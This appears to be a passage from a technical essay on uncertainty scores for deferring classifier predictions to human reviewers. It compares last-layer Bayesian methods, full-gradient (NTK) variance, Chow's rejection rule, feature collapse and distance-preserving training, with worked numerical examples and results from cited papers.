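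A Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights stops this, as Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. Their theorem concerns a classifier with two classes whose features come from a fixed ReLU network. The weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the confidence is the adjusted one from the Laplace method, sigmoid(|m|/√(1 + πv/8)). As δ grows without limit,

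limit of confidence(δx) ≤ sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ_min/8))

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector, and λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, is the variance of the weights in the direction that the data constrain most.

The proof uses the fact that once δx has settled in its final region, the features are δUx + c for some fixed matrix U and vector c. The logit m therefore grows in proportion to δ, and so does the square root of the variance v, because v is quadratic in the features. The factors of δ cancel in the ratio, leaving a constant that depends on the input's direction but not its distance. To get an upper bound for all directions, Kristiadi and colleagues replace the logit with the largest value, and the variance with the smallest, that a feature vector of the same length could produce.

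In the two-feature example, the Laplace approximation gave the weights a mean of (3.35, 0) and variances of 0.24 and 1. If an input's features point along (0.1, 1), mostly in the direction with no training data, and grow without limit, the ordinary confidence approaches 100% because the positive logit grows with them. The adjusted confidence levels off at about 63%, so a rule that defers below 90% sends the input to a reviewer however large its features become.

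The adjustment also leaves a two-class network's predictions unchanged, because it divides the logit by a positive number, which cannot change the logit's sign. Someone whose network has already passed its tests can add the score without repeating them.

### What a ceiling on distant inputs leaves open

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than one might infer from the 63%. For features along (1, 0), where all the training data lie, the adjusted confidence in the example climbs to 99.998%, which is also the theorem's upper bound. The bound is this high because it depends on λ_min, which tends to shrink as training data are added.

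Neither of the replacements that produce the ceiling involves δ, so the same ceiling holds for every input at every distance, including training examples. If a model is 99% confident about even one training image, its ceiling must be at least 99%. If the ceiling were below 90%, a rule that defers below 90% would defer every input. The ceiling therefore cannot separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Only the limits for particular directions, such as the 63%, could separate them, and the theorem does not guarantee that these limits are low for unfamiliar inputs.

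The theorem's distant inputs are ordinary ones multiplied by a large number, δ. Kristiadi and colleagues tried noise images scaled up a hundredfold, and acknowledge that the results are no longer images. Most of the unfamiliar inputs that matter for deferral are not distant in this sense. A scan of an abscess has pixel values in the same range as a scan of a tumour, so δ is 1, and a hospital cannot apply a limit for large δ to it.

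Even far from the training data, the confidence need not fall to 50%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, traces this to how fast the variance grows. Variance that grows with the square of the distance offsets the growth of the logit but doesn't bring the confidence down to 50%. The paper adds a term that grows with the cube of the distance, which drives the confidence down to an even split between the classes, and the proof covers more than two classes. The added term is designed to be negligible near the training data, so it does little for the abscess. In its basic form, it also depends on the input rather than the features, so the result is no longer strictly a last-layer score.

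### The argument from cost

Speed is an argument for last-layer scores that does not depend on the theorem. A system has to compute its score for every input, and methods that treat all the weights as uncertain are slow. On the CIFAR-10 test images, Kristiadi and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds for the plain network's predictions and 1.7 seconds with last-layer Laplace. Laplace approximations over all the layers took 100 or 151 seconds, depending on how they simplified the curvature matrix.

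For language models, memory can be an obstacle as well as time. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) applied two versions of one method to GPT-2, which at 124 million parameters is tiny by current standards. The last-layer version took about 15 minutes and 21 gigabytes of memory, while the version for all the weights took two and a half hours and 71 gigabytes.

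A weaker score that runs on every input can catch more errors than a better one that runs on only some. In the running example of 10,000 cases with 500 errors, deferring the 1,000 cases that the weaker score ranked most uncertain caught 300 of the errors. Suppose the operator had the resources to run a much better score on only a random half of the cases. That half would contain about 250 errors, so even a perfect ranking would catch fewer than the weaker score did. The operator could instead use the weaker score to choose which cases get the better one, but the better score would then miss any error that the weaker one rated as safe.

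This argument is strong for a robot that has to choose an action many times a second. It is weaker for a hospital, where a few extra seconds of computing per scan are minor compared with a radiologist's time, so the hospital should probably use the better score.

Wilson and colleagues deny that there is a trade-off. They conclude that a network's epistemic uncertainty comes from how it uses its features rather than from the features themselves. If they are right, an operator can save computation by treating the earlier layers as fixed, with almost no loss in the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

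### What the features discard

The objection to this takes one line. Since a last-layer score is a function *g* of the feature vector φ(x) alone,

if φ(x) = φ(x′), then g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)) for every g

This also applies to scores not yet invented and to any *g* fitted to labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs. Returning to the softmax output would not help either, because the logits are themselves a function of the features, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out. Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem does not solve this problem, because its ceiling holds even for a network that gives every input the same features.

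Two inputs with equal features also get the same answer from the model. This does no harm if the answer is right for both. If one scan shows a tumour and the other an abscess, the answer is wrong for at least one of them, and the system must defer both or neither.

Two inputs presumably seldom have exactly equal features when each vector holds a thousand decimal numbers, but the argument still holds if their features are close. If *g* changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between feature vectors, the scores of two inputs differ by at most *L* times the distance between their features. A steeper *g* can separate their scores more, but it also magnifies small differences among familiar inputs, so reviewers receive more cases that the model would have got right.

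In practice, how well *g* can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs depends on how much the two groups' feature distributions overlap. If the distributions are identical, every *g* has an AUROC of 0.5. Partial overlap limits even the best *g*. The operator may also be unable to find the best *g*, since Li and colleagues argue that choosing the feature directions that matter requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which the operator usually lacks.

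### Feature collapse and the ignored variable

In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) define feature collapse as the mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. They expect it because ordinary training rewards a network only for getting the labels right, and dropping whatever does not help with the labels can even improve accuracy. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell cars from trucks. Its training does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from either, and it may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence if the dog shares the features that set trucks apart from cars.

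van Amersfoort and colleagues reduce the problem to two variables, x₁ and x₂. In the training data both follow a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one. The label is the sign of x₁, except that noise occasionally flips it. The most accurate classifier possible looks at x₁ and ignores x₂. Now the input (1, 1000) arrives. Its second value is a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data, and the classifier treats it exactly as it would treat (1, 0).

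A calculation with Bayesian regression shows that the score itself is not at fault. Suppose there are 99 training examples and, as before, λ and σ² are both 1. If the network keeps only x₁ as a feature, the epistemic variance at (1, 1000) is about 0.01, as low as for a typical training example. If it keeps both variables, the variance is about 10,000. The formula is the same in both cases, and it gives a high variance when its input includes x₂, the value that should trigger an alarm.

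Whether there should be an alarm is a separate question that depends on what the inputs measure. If x₁ and x₂ are medical measurements, van Amersfoort and colleagues say, such an abnormal value is presumably worth noticing. If x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it, however extreme it is. The training data are identical in both cases, so the network cannot learn from the labels which case applies, and somebody has to decide which changes in the input should count.

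Most proposed remedies build that decision into training. Penalizing features only for not varying smoothly is not enough, because a network that gives the same output for every input is perfectly smooth. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore also penalize features that change too little when the input changes, and *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) likewise concludes that the feature extractor needs a constraint. Such a constraint can reduce accuracy, since the network must represent changes that are irrelevant to the labels. It also doesn't help someone who has been given a network they cannot retrain.

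A defender of last-layer scores could reply that a network pretrained on very broad data keeps far more information than any single task needs. Li and colleagues doubt this helps much, because they think larger models and datasets leave the basic mismatch in place: training a classifier still doesn't address whether an input belongs to the training distribution.

### Only the ranking of errors matters

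An operator could check whether the classifier makes more mistakes when x₂ is extreme, and the answer would differ between the medical measurement and the planet's temperature. On the third view, deferral requires only that the score rank the cases the model gets wrong above those it gets right, and that someone has tested it on the kind of cases where it will be used. The score need not measure ignorance or anything else in particular.

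The view rests on Chow's rule, under which a system answers when its chance of being wrong is no greater than the harm of a deferral divided by the harm of a wrong answer. The argument for using a threshold doesn't depend on the size of these harms. Suppose a system answers a case with a 10% chance of error and defers one with a 2% chance. Deferring the first and answering the second would lower the expected number of wrong answers without changing coverage. An optimal rule leaves no such swap to make, so it must answer every case below some chance of error and defer every case above it.

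Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out the rule in general form and also shows that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected cases varies with the threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold from a 5% chance of error to 4% sends another 200 cases to review. Each has a chance of error between 4% and 5%, so together they contain about eight to ten errors. If the probabilities are correct, adding up the expected errors in such groups makes it possible to calculate the expected error rate at any threshold without any labelled cases.

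*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best rule for deferring has the same form whether the operator sets a penalty for each deferral, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. The system should compute *r(x)*, the expected loss of its answer given the input, then answer if *r(x)* is below a threshold and defer if it is above. At exactly the threshold, it may have to choose at random. The result holds for any fixed classifier, including a bad one. The rule needs only a "proper" score, the paper's term for one that puts inputs in the same order as *r(x)*.

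*r(x)* includes neither the amount of training data near an input nor the input's distance from that data. If the model has a 30% chance of getting a blurred scan wrong and the same chance with a rare tumour, the two belong at the same place in the queue, although the uncertainty is aleatoric for the scan and epistemic for the tumour. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a score flags an ambiguous image of a familiar class, because the image is not from a new distribution. But flagging such an image may well be correct for deferral, since the model is likely to get it wrong.

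The score's values can also be quite wrong without changing the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example of Chow's rule with two classes and a deferral cost of 0.2. The system answers "positive" when the probability of that class is above 0.8, so it gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about their confidence function except how it orders the inputs, so they are willing to use the softmax output, which others had criticized as a measure of probability. They require only that an ideal score never rank a case with a larger loss above one with a smaller loss, and they concede that nobody can expect to have one.

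If only the order of the scores matters, one can also train a score to predict errors directly. One of the two algorithms that Franc and colleagues propose fits a regression to a classifier's losses on labelled examples, and the classifier can be a black box. Such a score would still miss feature collapse if its only input were the frozen features, but it would at least be trained to predict the quantity the operator cares about.

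The main weakness is that nobody knows *r(x)*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a classifier reports 95% confidence for both "tumour" and "benign" answers but is right only 85% of the time about the benign ones. A higher threshold for "benign" can defer those answers while still accepting the "tumour" ones, which a single threshold cannot do. This works when the errors differ between classes and show up in labelled cases.

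Testing on labelled data does not work for kinds of case that are missing from the data. In the two-variable example, suppose noise flips 5% of the labels. If x₂ is the planet's temperature, the classifier has a 5% chance of error at (1, 1000), as it does everywhere else, and deferring that input gains nothing. If a value of 1000 means that a faulty instrument has also scrambled x₁, the chance is closer to 50%. An operator can find out which is true by collecting inputs with extreme values of x₂ and counting the mistakes, but only if somebody first suspects x₂. Similarly, a hospital whose test scans include no abscesses will measure a risk that leaves abscesses out. Testing is hardest for cases that nobody foresaw, which are the ones where people most want a measure of unfamiliarity.

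### The questions that divide the views

The theorem about distant inputs, the equal-features argument and Chow's rule are all valid, and none of them contradicts the others. The disagreement is over facts about trained networks and the people who use them:

- How much uncertainty does a score miss by treating the earlier layers as fixed? If Wilson and colleagues are right that it misses almost none, the expensive methods have little to offer.
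- How often do unfamiliar inputs end up with the features of familiar ones? The equal-features argument is decisive where this is common and has little practical force where it is rare.
- Do high scores fall on the model's errors, or mostly on unusual inputs that it handles correctly?
- Does a threshold that someone chose on old cases still give an acceptable error rate, and a manageable number of deferrals, on new ones?
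- Do findings from image classifiers with ten or a hundred classes carry over to language models, which write their answers out as text?
- Do the people or models that receive the deferred cases get more of them right than the original model would have?

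## Whether fixing the earlier layers understates the uncertainty

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning seem to disagree about how treating the earlier layers as fixed affects an uncertainty score. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues argue that a Bayesian last layer underestimates epistemic uncertainty because it ignores uncertainty in the earlier weights. Wilson and colleagues found no practical difference between last-layer scores and scores that treat every weight as uncertain.

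### A gradient for every weight

Both papers start from the same approximation, that a network's output changes linearly with small changes to its trained weights. The gradient for each weight is how fast the output changes as that weight changes. If g(x) is the list of these gradients for an input x, Bayesian regression can use g(x) in place of the features φ(x), and the resulting variance reflects uncertainty in every weight.

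The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the product g(x)ᵀg(x′) for two inputs x and x′. It measures how much a small training step on one input would change the output for the other. Using this kernel in the Gaussian-process formula gives the same variance as regression on the gradients.

The gradient for an output-layer weight is the feature that the weight multiplies. The last-layer features are therefore one part of g(x), and the gradients of the earlier weights are the rest, which is usually far larger. For example, the image classifier that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested has 512 features and about five million weights.

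In the two-variable example, where the label depends only on x₁, the extra gradients can distinguish inputs that have the same last-layer feature. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, and outputs w × h, and that training ends with w = 1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0. The only feature is h, which equals x₁, so it is the same for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000). The gradients of the output with respect to w, v₁ and v₂ are x₁, x₁ and x₂, which gives (1, 1, 0) for the first input and (1, 1, 1000) for the second.

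With 99 training examples and λ = σ² = 1, the last-layer variance is about 0.01 for both inputs. The full-gradient variance is about 0.01 for the first and about 10,000 for the second. The training data show only that v₂ is close to zero, and a small error in v₂ produces a large error in the output when x₂ is 1000.

### A correction built from the features

Using all the gradients is expensive. The direct calculation takes on the order of N³ + N²p operations for N training examples and p weights, far more than a Bayesian last layer needs. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues therefore look for a shortcut. They fit a matrix A that predicts the earlier layers' gradients from the last-layer features as well as a linear map can on the training data. They then use the predictions Aφ(x) in place of the real gradients, and the variance simplifies to

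corrected variance = φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹φ

The standard formula with λ = 1 has I where this one has (I + AᵀA)⁻¹. The correction therefore widens the prior on the output weights, and A determines by how much in each direction. Since AᵀA is never negative in any direction, the prior never becomes narrower. This gives the paper's main theorem, that the corrected variance is at least as large as the standard one for every input.

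In the earlier example with 99 training examples at (1, 0), suppose AᵀA is 3 in both directions, so the prior variance of each weight rises from 1 to 4. The variance at (1, 0) stays close to 0.01 because the data already determine that weight, but the variance at (0, 1) rises from 1 to 4.

The theorem does not show that the larger variance is more accurate. A variance can be too large, and widening the prior would also enlarge a last-layer variance. Experiments are needed to tell whether the correction helps.

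Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues first tested the correction on five small regression datasets. It improved on the standard last layer in all five, as measured by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predicted distribution gives the true values a higher probability. On the concrete strength dataset, for example, it fell from 3.39 to 3.10. They also trained a network on red wines and used the variance to pick out white ones, and the correction raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.96.

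The largest gain came in a decision problem where a program repeatedly chose among five options. One option gave a large reward, but only in rare circumstances, so a program that underestimated its uncertainty never discovered it. On the hardest version, the standard last layer's loss relative to the best choices was 55.8, on a scale where choosing at random gives 100. The correction reduced this loss to 21.8.

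A variational last layer, which also treats only the output weights as uncertain, performed nearly as well as the correction in several of these tests. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the wines and a loss of 24.4 on the decision problem. This suggests much of the improvement does not require any information from the earlier layers.

The gains on images were smaller. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 on house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02. Both CIFAR-100 figures are poor. Ordinary softmax reached 0.89 on the same pair of datasets in the tests by Harrison and colleagues, although with a different network.

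### Comparing the last layer with the whole network

The correction only approximates the full-gradient variance. Wilson and colleagues computed scores from the full gradients and compared them directly with last-layer scores, in theory and then in experiments.

Their theory concerns the Bayes free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood of the training labels, so lower is better. They derive its limit for networks with random, untrained weights as the layers' widths and the number of training examples grow in proportion.

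When the layers are much wider than the number of examples, the last-layer kernel and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) both approach the lowest possible free energy, (1 + ln 2π)/2 or about 1.42 per example, if the prior strength is right. When there are many more examples than units, only the NTK can. The last layer has too few features to fit that many arbitrary labels with a weighted sum, so its free energy grows without limit as the assumed noise shrinks.

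The theory finds the last layer worse only in this regime, but the regime is common. Wilson and colleagues note that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 features, while ImageNet has 1.28 million training images.

They argue that the disadvantage disappears with training. When they recalculated the free energy while training small networks, the last layer's value ended up below the NTK's. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because once the network fits its training labels, the regression has almost nothing left to fit, and the free energy mostly reflects how much the prior lets predictions vary at the training points. The NTK is the last-layer kernel plus a contribution from the earlier layers, so with equal prior strengths, which most of these tests used, it always allows more variation. The last layer would therefore have the lower free energy even if the earlier layers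 mattered a great deal for unfamiliar inputs.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions prevent a direct link to trained networks on realistic data. One assumption is that the labels are random numbers unrelated to the inputs. Their experiments are therefore the better evidence for their conclusion.

To get a score, they usually drew ten random sets of weights around the trained ones, refitted the linear approximation from each, and measured how much the predictions varied. One version let all the weights change, and the other only those of the last layer. The next table shows results for four networks, with the variance of the highest class probability as the score. The AUROC for unfamiliar images compares them only with familiar images that the network classified correctly.

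| Training data | Task | Last layer | All weights | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Errors | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar images | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Errors | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar images | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| House numbers | Errors | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| House numbers | Unfamiliar images | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet | Errors | 0.81 | 0.81 | not run |
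| ImageNet | Unfamiliar images | 0.77 | 0.80 | not run |

Across their eight image tests, the last layer led by an average of 1.1% on errors, and the full version led by an average of 1.2% on unfamiliar images. Individual gaps reached 7% in the last layer's favour and 6% in the full version's. On ImageNet, the full version detected unfamiliar images better when the score was variance, but the last layer did better with mutual information, at 0.92 against 0.90.

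The last-layer version usually needed far fewer computing resources. On CIFAR-10 it took 34 seconds, compared with seven and a half minutes for the full version. On ImageNet it took about 11 hours, compared with about 22, and used 15 gigabytes of memory, compared with 66.

Wilson and colleagues also used GPT-2 to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The last-layer score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.842 for the full version, and needed about a tenth of the time and less than a third of the memory. They report no statistical difference in AUROC, but the standard deviations over five runs were 0.025 and 0.015. The test was therefore too small to rule out a real difference of about 0.02, and it included no unfamiliar text.

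### What ensembles and earlier work add

In the table from Wilson and colleagues, the deep ensemble is never clearly better at detecting errors, and on house numbers it is much worse, although they describe deep ensembles as the strongest method overall.

The full version does better on unfamiliar images, especially when mutual information is the score. In all five tests on the larger networks that included an ensemble, the ensemble came first, the full version second and the last-layer version third. Their AUROCs were 0.957, 0.935 and 0.906 for the network trained on house numbers, and much closer for CIFAR-100, at 0.891, 0.887 and 0.878. On two much smaller networks, the full version beat the ensemble.

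This ordering fits poorly with Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. Each member of an ensemble learns its own features, the full version lets one network's features shift slightly, and the last-layer version keeps them fixed. If uncertainty about the features did not matter, it is hard to see why detection of unfamiliar images would improve as the features are allowed to vary more. However, the improvement takes a lot of computing time, almost 48 hours for the CIFAR-10 ensemble.

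An earlier comparison by Brosse and colleagues has a similar limitation. They applied four sampling methods to the last layer and to the whole network, and judged them partly by the average selective risk across thresholds, which is close to what an operator cares about. They concluded that there was "limited value in adding multiple uncertainty layers". But all their full-network versions started from the same trained weights, so they tested variation around one solution, much as Wilson and colleagues' linear approximation does. Neither comparison measures how much the features would differ between training runs.

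Watson, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks* that networks trained to maximize the marginal likelihood of a Bayesian last layer are typically overconfident away from the training data because their features overfit. They address this with a prior on how the model's output changes with its input. This requires changing how the network is trained, so it doesn't help someone whose network is already frozen.

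### A larger variance or a different order

With the same prior and noise, the full-gradient variance is never smaller than the last-layer variance, because treating more weights as uncertain can only give the prediction more ways to vary. In that sense, fixing the earlier layers understates the uncertainty. Wilson et al. and Calvo-Ordoñez et al. can both accept this, but they disagree about whether the omitted variance is useful.

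The two papers' results look contradictory on the four regression datasets they share. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' correction improved the negative log-likelihood on all four. In Wilson and colleagues' tests, the last-layer version scored better than the full version on three of those four, and on seven of the nine datasets overall.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups tuned their methods differently. Wilson and colleagues adjusted the overall scale of each method's variance on validation data. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues describe choosing the noise variance that way, but their formulas keep the prior variance of the output weights at 1. Negative log-likelihood penalizes variances that are too large or too small, so their standard last layer may have scored worse largely because its variances were on the wrong scale. An operator could correct that by multiplying every variance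 by one number.

Such a rescaling does not change the order of the inputs. If the threshold is fixed, a larger variance sends more cases to review, but the operator could get the same result by lowering the threshold. The correction is therefore worth having for deferral only if it changes the order of the inputs.

Fixing the earlier layers can understate the uncertainty more for some inputs than for others, which changes the order in which the system defers them. In the example with 99 training examples at (1, 0), the standard variance is 0.36 for an input at (6, 0) and 0.25 for one at (0, 0.5), so the system defers the input at (6, 0) first. Widening the prior variance to 4 to correct for the fixed layers leaves the variance at (6, 0) at 0.36 but raises the variance at (0, 0.5) to 1, which reverses the order. The increase in AUROC on the wines shows that the correction also changed the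 order in practice, and improved it.

### Inputs with the same features

No correction of this kind can give different variances to two inputs with the same last-layer features. The matrix A comes from the training data and is the same for every input, so the corrected variance still depends only on φ(x).

In the small network with one hidden unit, the correction loses the gradient for v₂, the only one that differs between the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000). The fitted map predicts the gradient for v₁ perfectly from the feature x₁, but it predicts about zero for the v₂ gradient because x₂ is unrelated to x₁ in the training data. The corrected variance is therefore about 0.01 for both inputs, although the full-gradient variance of the second is about 10,000.

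Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that their variance is close to the full variance if the features predict the gradients well on both training and test inputs. They define a measure of how much of the gradients the features can't predict, but don't report its value. They show that a few directions account for most of the NTK in their networks, but note that the last-layer features may not capture those directions.

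Full gradients can fail too. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for two inputs, the weights leading into it have zero gradient for both, so those gradients don't show how the inputs differed at that unit. Full gradients also respond to an extreme x₂ whether it is relevant to the prediction, as a medical measurement might be, or irrelevant, like the temperature of a distant planet, so some of the extra deferrals would be unnecessary.

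Neither paper tests unfamiliar inputs chosen because their features match those of familiar ones. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used white wines, house numbers and CIFAR-100. Wilson and colleagues used similar standard collections, including photographs of plants for the ImageNet network. Some of these images may share features with training images, but they would barely change an average over the whole collection. Suppose 2% of the unfamiliar images share features in this way. If a last-layer score ranks those images no better than chance, the full gradients rank them perfectly, and the two scores agree on everything else, their AUROCs differ by only 0.01.

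The gap that Wilson and colleagues found on unfamiliar images is an average, so it is consistent with earlier layers adding either a little uncertainty for many inputs or a great deal for a few. A test could distinguish these cases by comparing the two scores only on unfamiliar inputs whose last-layer features nearly match those of a training example.

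## Whether unfamiliar inputs still look unfamiliar to the network

How often unfamiliar inputs get familiar features depends on what the network learned in training. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then gave it photographs of dogs. The classifier correctly labeled 95% of new images from the three classes, but the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, which the network had never had to tell apart from dogs.

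Failure is likely in this example because the network has few classes and the unfamiliar class closely resembles one of them. A network that has to separate a thousand classes presumably needs features that distinguish more kinds of object.

### An oracle for the overlap

Li and colleagues measured overlap in larger networks with a linear classifier they call an oracle. They trained it to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using features from networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, then tested it on images it had not seen. A real system couldn't do this, because its operator would need a supply of the unfamiliar inputs beforehand. The oracle is meant to approximate the best that any score computed from those features could do.

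The unfamiliar images came from three collections: photographs of textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects from outside the thousand classes. Two of the networks were convolutional and two were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On the harder collections, the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar images for any of the four networks.

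Li and colleagues then split the error of the Mahalanobis distance, defined as one minus its AUROC, into parts. They attribute the oracle's error to indistinguishable features. They then recomputed the distance using only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal directions of the familiar and unfamiliar features combined, kept the number of directions that gave the highest AUROC, and attributed the gain over the ordinary distance to irrelevant features. For example, suppose the AUROC is 0.75 for the ordinary distance, 0.86 for the distance in the best directions and 0.90 for the oracle. The total error is then 0.25, of which 0.10 is due to indistinguishable features, 0.11 is due to irrelevant ones and 0.04 is unexplained.

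In the tests, restricting the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. Much of the failure therefore occurred because the score did not reflect differences that were present in the features, rather than because of feature collapse.

Mahalanobis distance can miss a large shift in one direction when it sums over many others. Suppose a network has 1,000 whitened features, each following a standard Gaussian on familiar images. The squared distance of a familiar image then averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Shifting an image by five standard deviations along one direction raises that average by only 25, which is well within the normal variation. If the score uses just 32 directions, including the shifted one, the average for familiar images is 32 and the standard deviation is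 8, so the same increase is about three standard deviations.

It is hard to know which directions to keep. Li and colleagues found that the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on the textures and on the plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount uninformative directions using training data alone, improved detection little or not at all for the transformers. Li and colleagues also gradually replaced the covariance matrix of the class Gaussians used in the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the identity. As they did so, the Gaussians fit the training features steadily worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

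Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible, which is too strong. A linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would catch, and the Mahalanobis distance is not linear. Still, in all twelve networks they compared, the best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle. Because the oracle was also trained on the right kind of unfamiliar image, an operator should probably expect a higher error than the oracle's.

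### Why more training data can make detection worse

Li and colleagues also tested last-layer Laplace directly. They fitted a Bayesian output layer to the frozen features of a network trained on ImageNet, to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples, the layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary output layer with a single set of weights.

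In Bayesian regression on last-layer features, the variance for an input with features φ is φᵀSφ, where S = (λI + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹ and Φ contains the features of the training examples. Each new training example adds a term to ΦᵀΦ that is never negative in any direction, so the variance for every input either falls or stays the same. It stays at its prior value only in directions where the training features are exactly zero, and real features nearly always vary a little in every direction. The Laplace approximation for classifiers behaves similarly, although refitting the weights also changes how much each example counts.

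Suppose the training features alternate between (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), so the second direction is almost unused. A familiar input has features (1, 0) and a logit of 3, and an unfamiliar input has features (0, 4) and a logit of 4. For the next table, we use the regression covariance with λ = σ² = 1, hold the logits fixed, and compute the adjusted confidence as in the Laplace method.

| Training examples | Variance, familiar | Variance, unfamiliar | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar |
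|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 8.0 | 95.2% | 87.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 95.3% | 98.0% |

If a system defers the least confident cases first, it starts with the unfamiliar input when there are 100 examples but with the familiar one when there are 10,000. With 10,000 examples, the variance is so small that the confidence is almost the same as the ordinary softmax value.

The variance is still far higher for the unfamiliar input than for the familiar one. A system that defers on the variance would therefore still rank the two correctly, although an old threshold of, say, 0.5 would no longer trigger any deferrals. The deterioration that Li and colleagues found is a strong reason not to rely on adjusted confidence when training data are plentiful, but it does not show that variance is a poor way to rank inputs.

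They conclude more broadly that epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity must be different things, because unlimited training data would remove uncertainty about the weights but inputs from other sources would still exist. This is right for a linear model with a fixed number of features, but not for a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel, where a training example has almost no effect on the variance at distant feature vectors. A million more examples around (1, 0) would leave the variance at (100, 0) close to 1. This helps only if the unfamiliar input's features are far from those of the training data.

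### Training the features to preserve distance

Several methods try to guarantee distant features by changing how the network is trained. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, require the features h(x) to satisfy a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, condition for any two inputs:

L₁ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x − x′‖

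The constants L₁ and L₂ are positive. The left side prevents feature collapse by requiring the distance between two inputs' features to be at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the inputs. The right side stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would make the network fragile and worsen its predictions on new data.

Neural networks can approximate this condition with residual connections, which add a layer's input x to its output f(x). If f stretches the distance between any two inputs by a factor of at most α, and α is below 1, then the sums x + f(x) are at least (1 − α) and at most (1 + α) times as far apart as the inputs. Spectral normalization controls α by rescaling each weight matrix so that it stretches no vector by more than a chosen factor.

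The guarantee weakens with depth. With α = 0.5, ten such layers could shrink a distance to a thousandth or stretch it 58-fold. Other parts of the network can also break the guarantee. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* found that batch normalization, a standard step that rescales a layer's values, could stretch distances about twelvefold in trained networks. The condition can hold at best for the images that actually occur, because its left side cannot hold for every possible pair. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers and a typical feature vector of 512 or 640, and no continuous function can map that many numbers to so few without giving some different images the same features.

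The choice of distance between inputs is also a problem. Suppose that a scan of an abscess differs from a scan of a tumour only in one small patch, so the two are 2 apart in pixel values, and that a change in brightness moves a scan by 20. With L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 1, the abscess can move the features by at most 2, and the brightness change must move them by at least 2. The condition therefore guarantees that the brightness change looks at least as unfamiliar as the abscess. Liu and colleagues expect the two bounds to make distances between features reflect meaningful differences, but the inequality does not ensure this if it measures distance in pixel values.

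### Five versions of the remedy

The main methods differ in how they constrain the features and in the score they compute from them.

| Method | Constraint during training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | Distance to the nearest class centre |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization, residual connections | Gaussian-process output layer with random features |
| DUE | The same, also applied to batch normalization | Gaussian process with representative points |
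| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) | Spectral normalization, residual connections | Density of class Gaussians fitted after training |
| MIR | Reconstruction of the input | Density of class Gaussians fitted after training |

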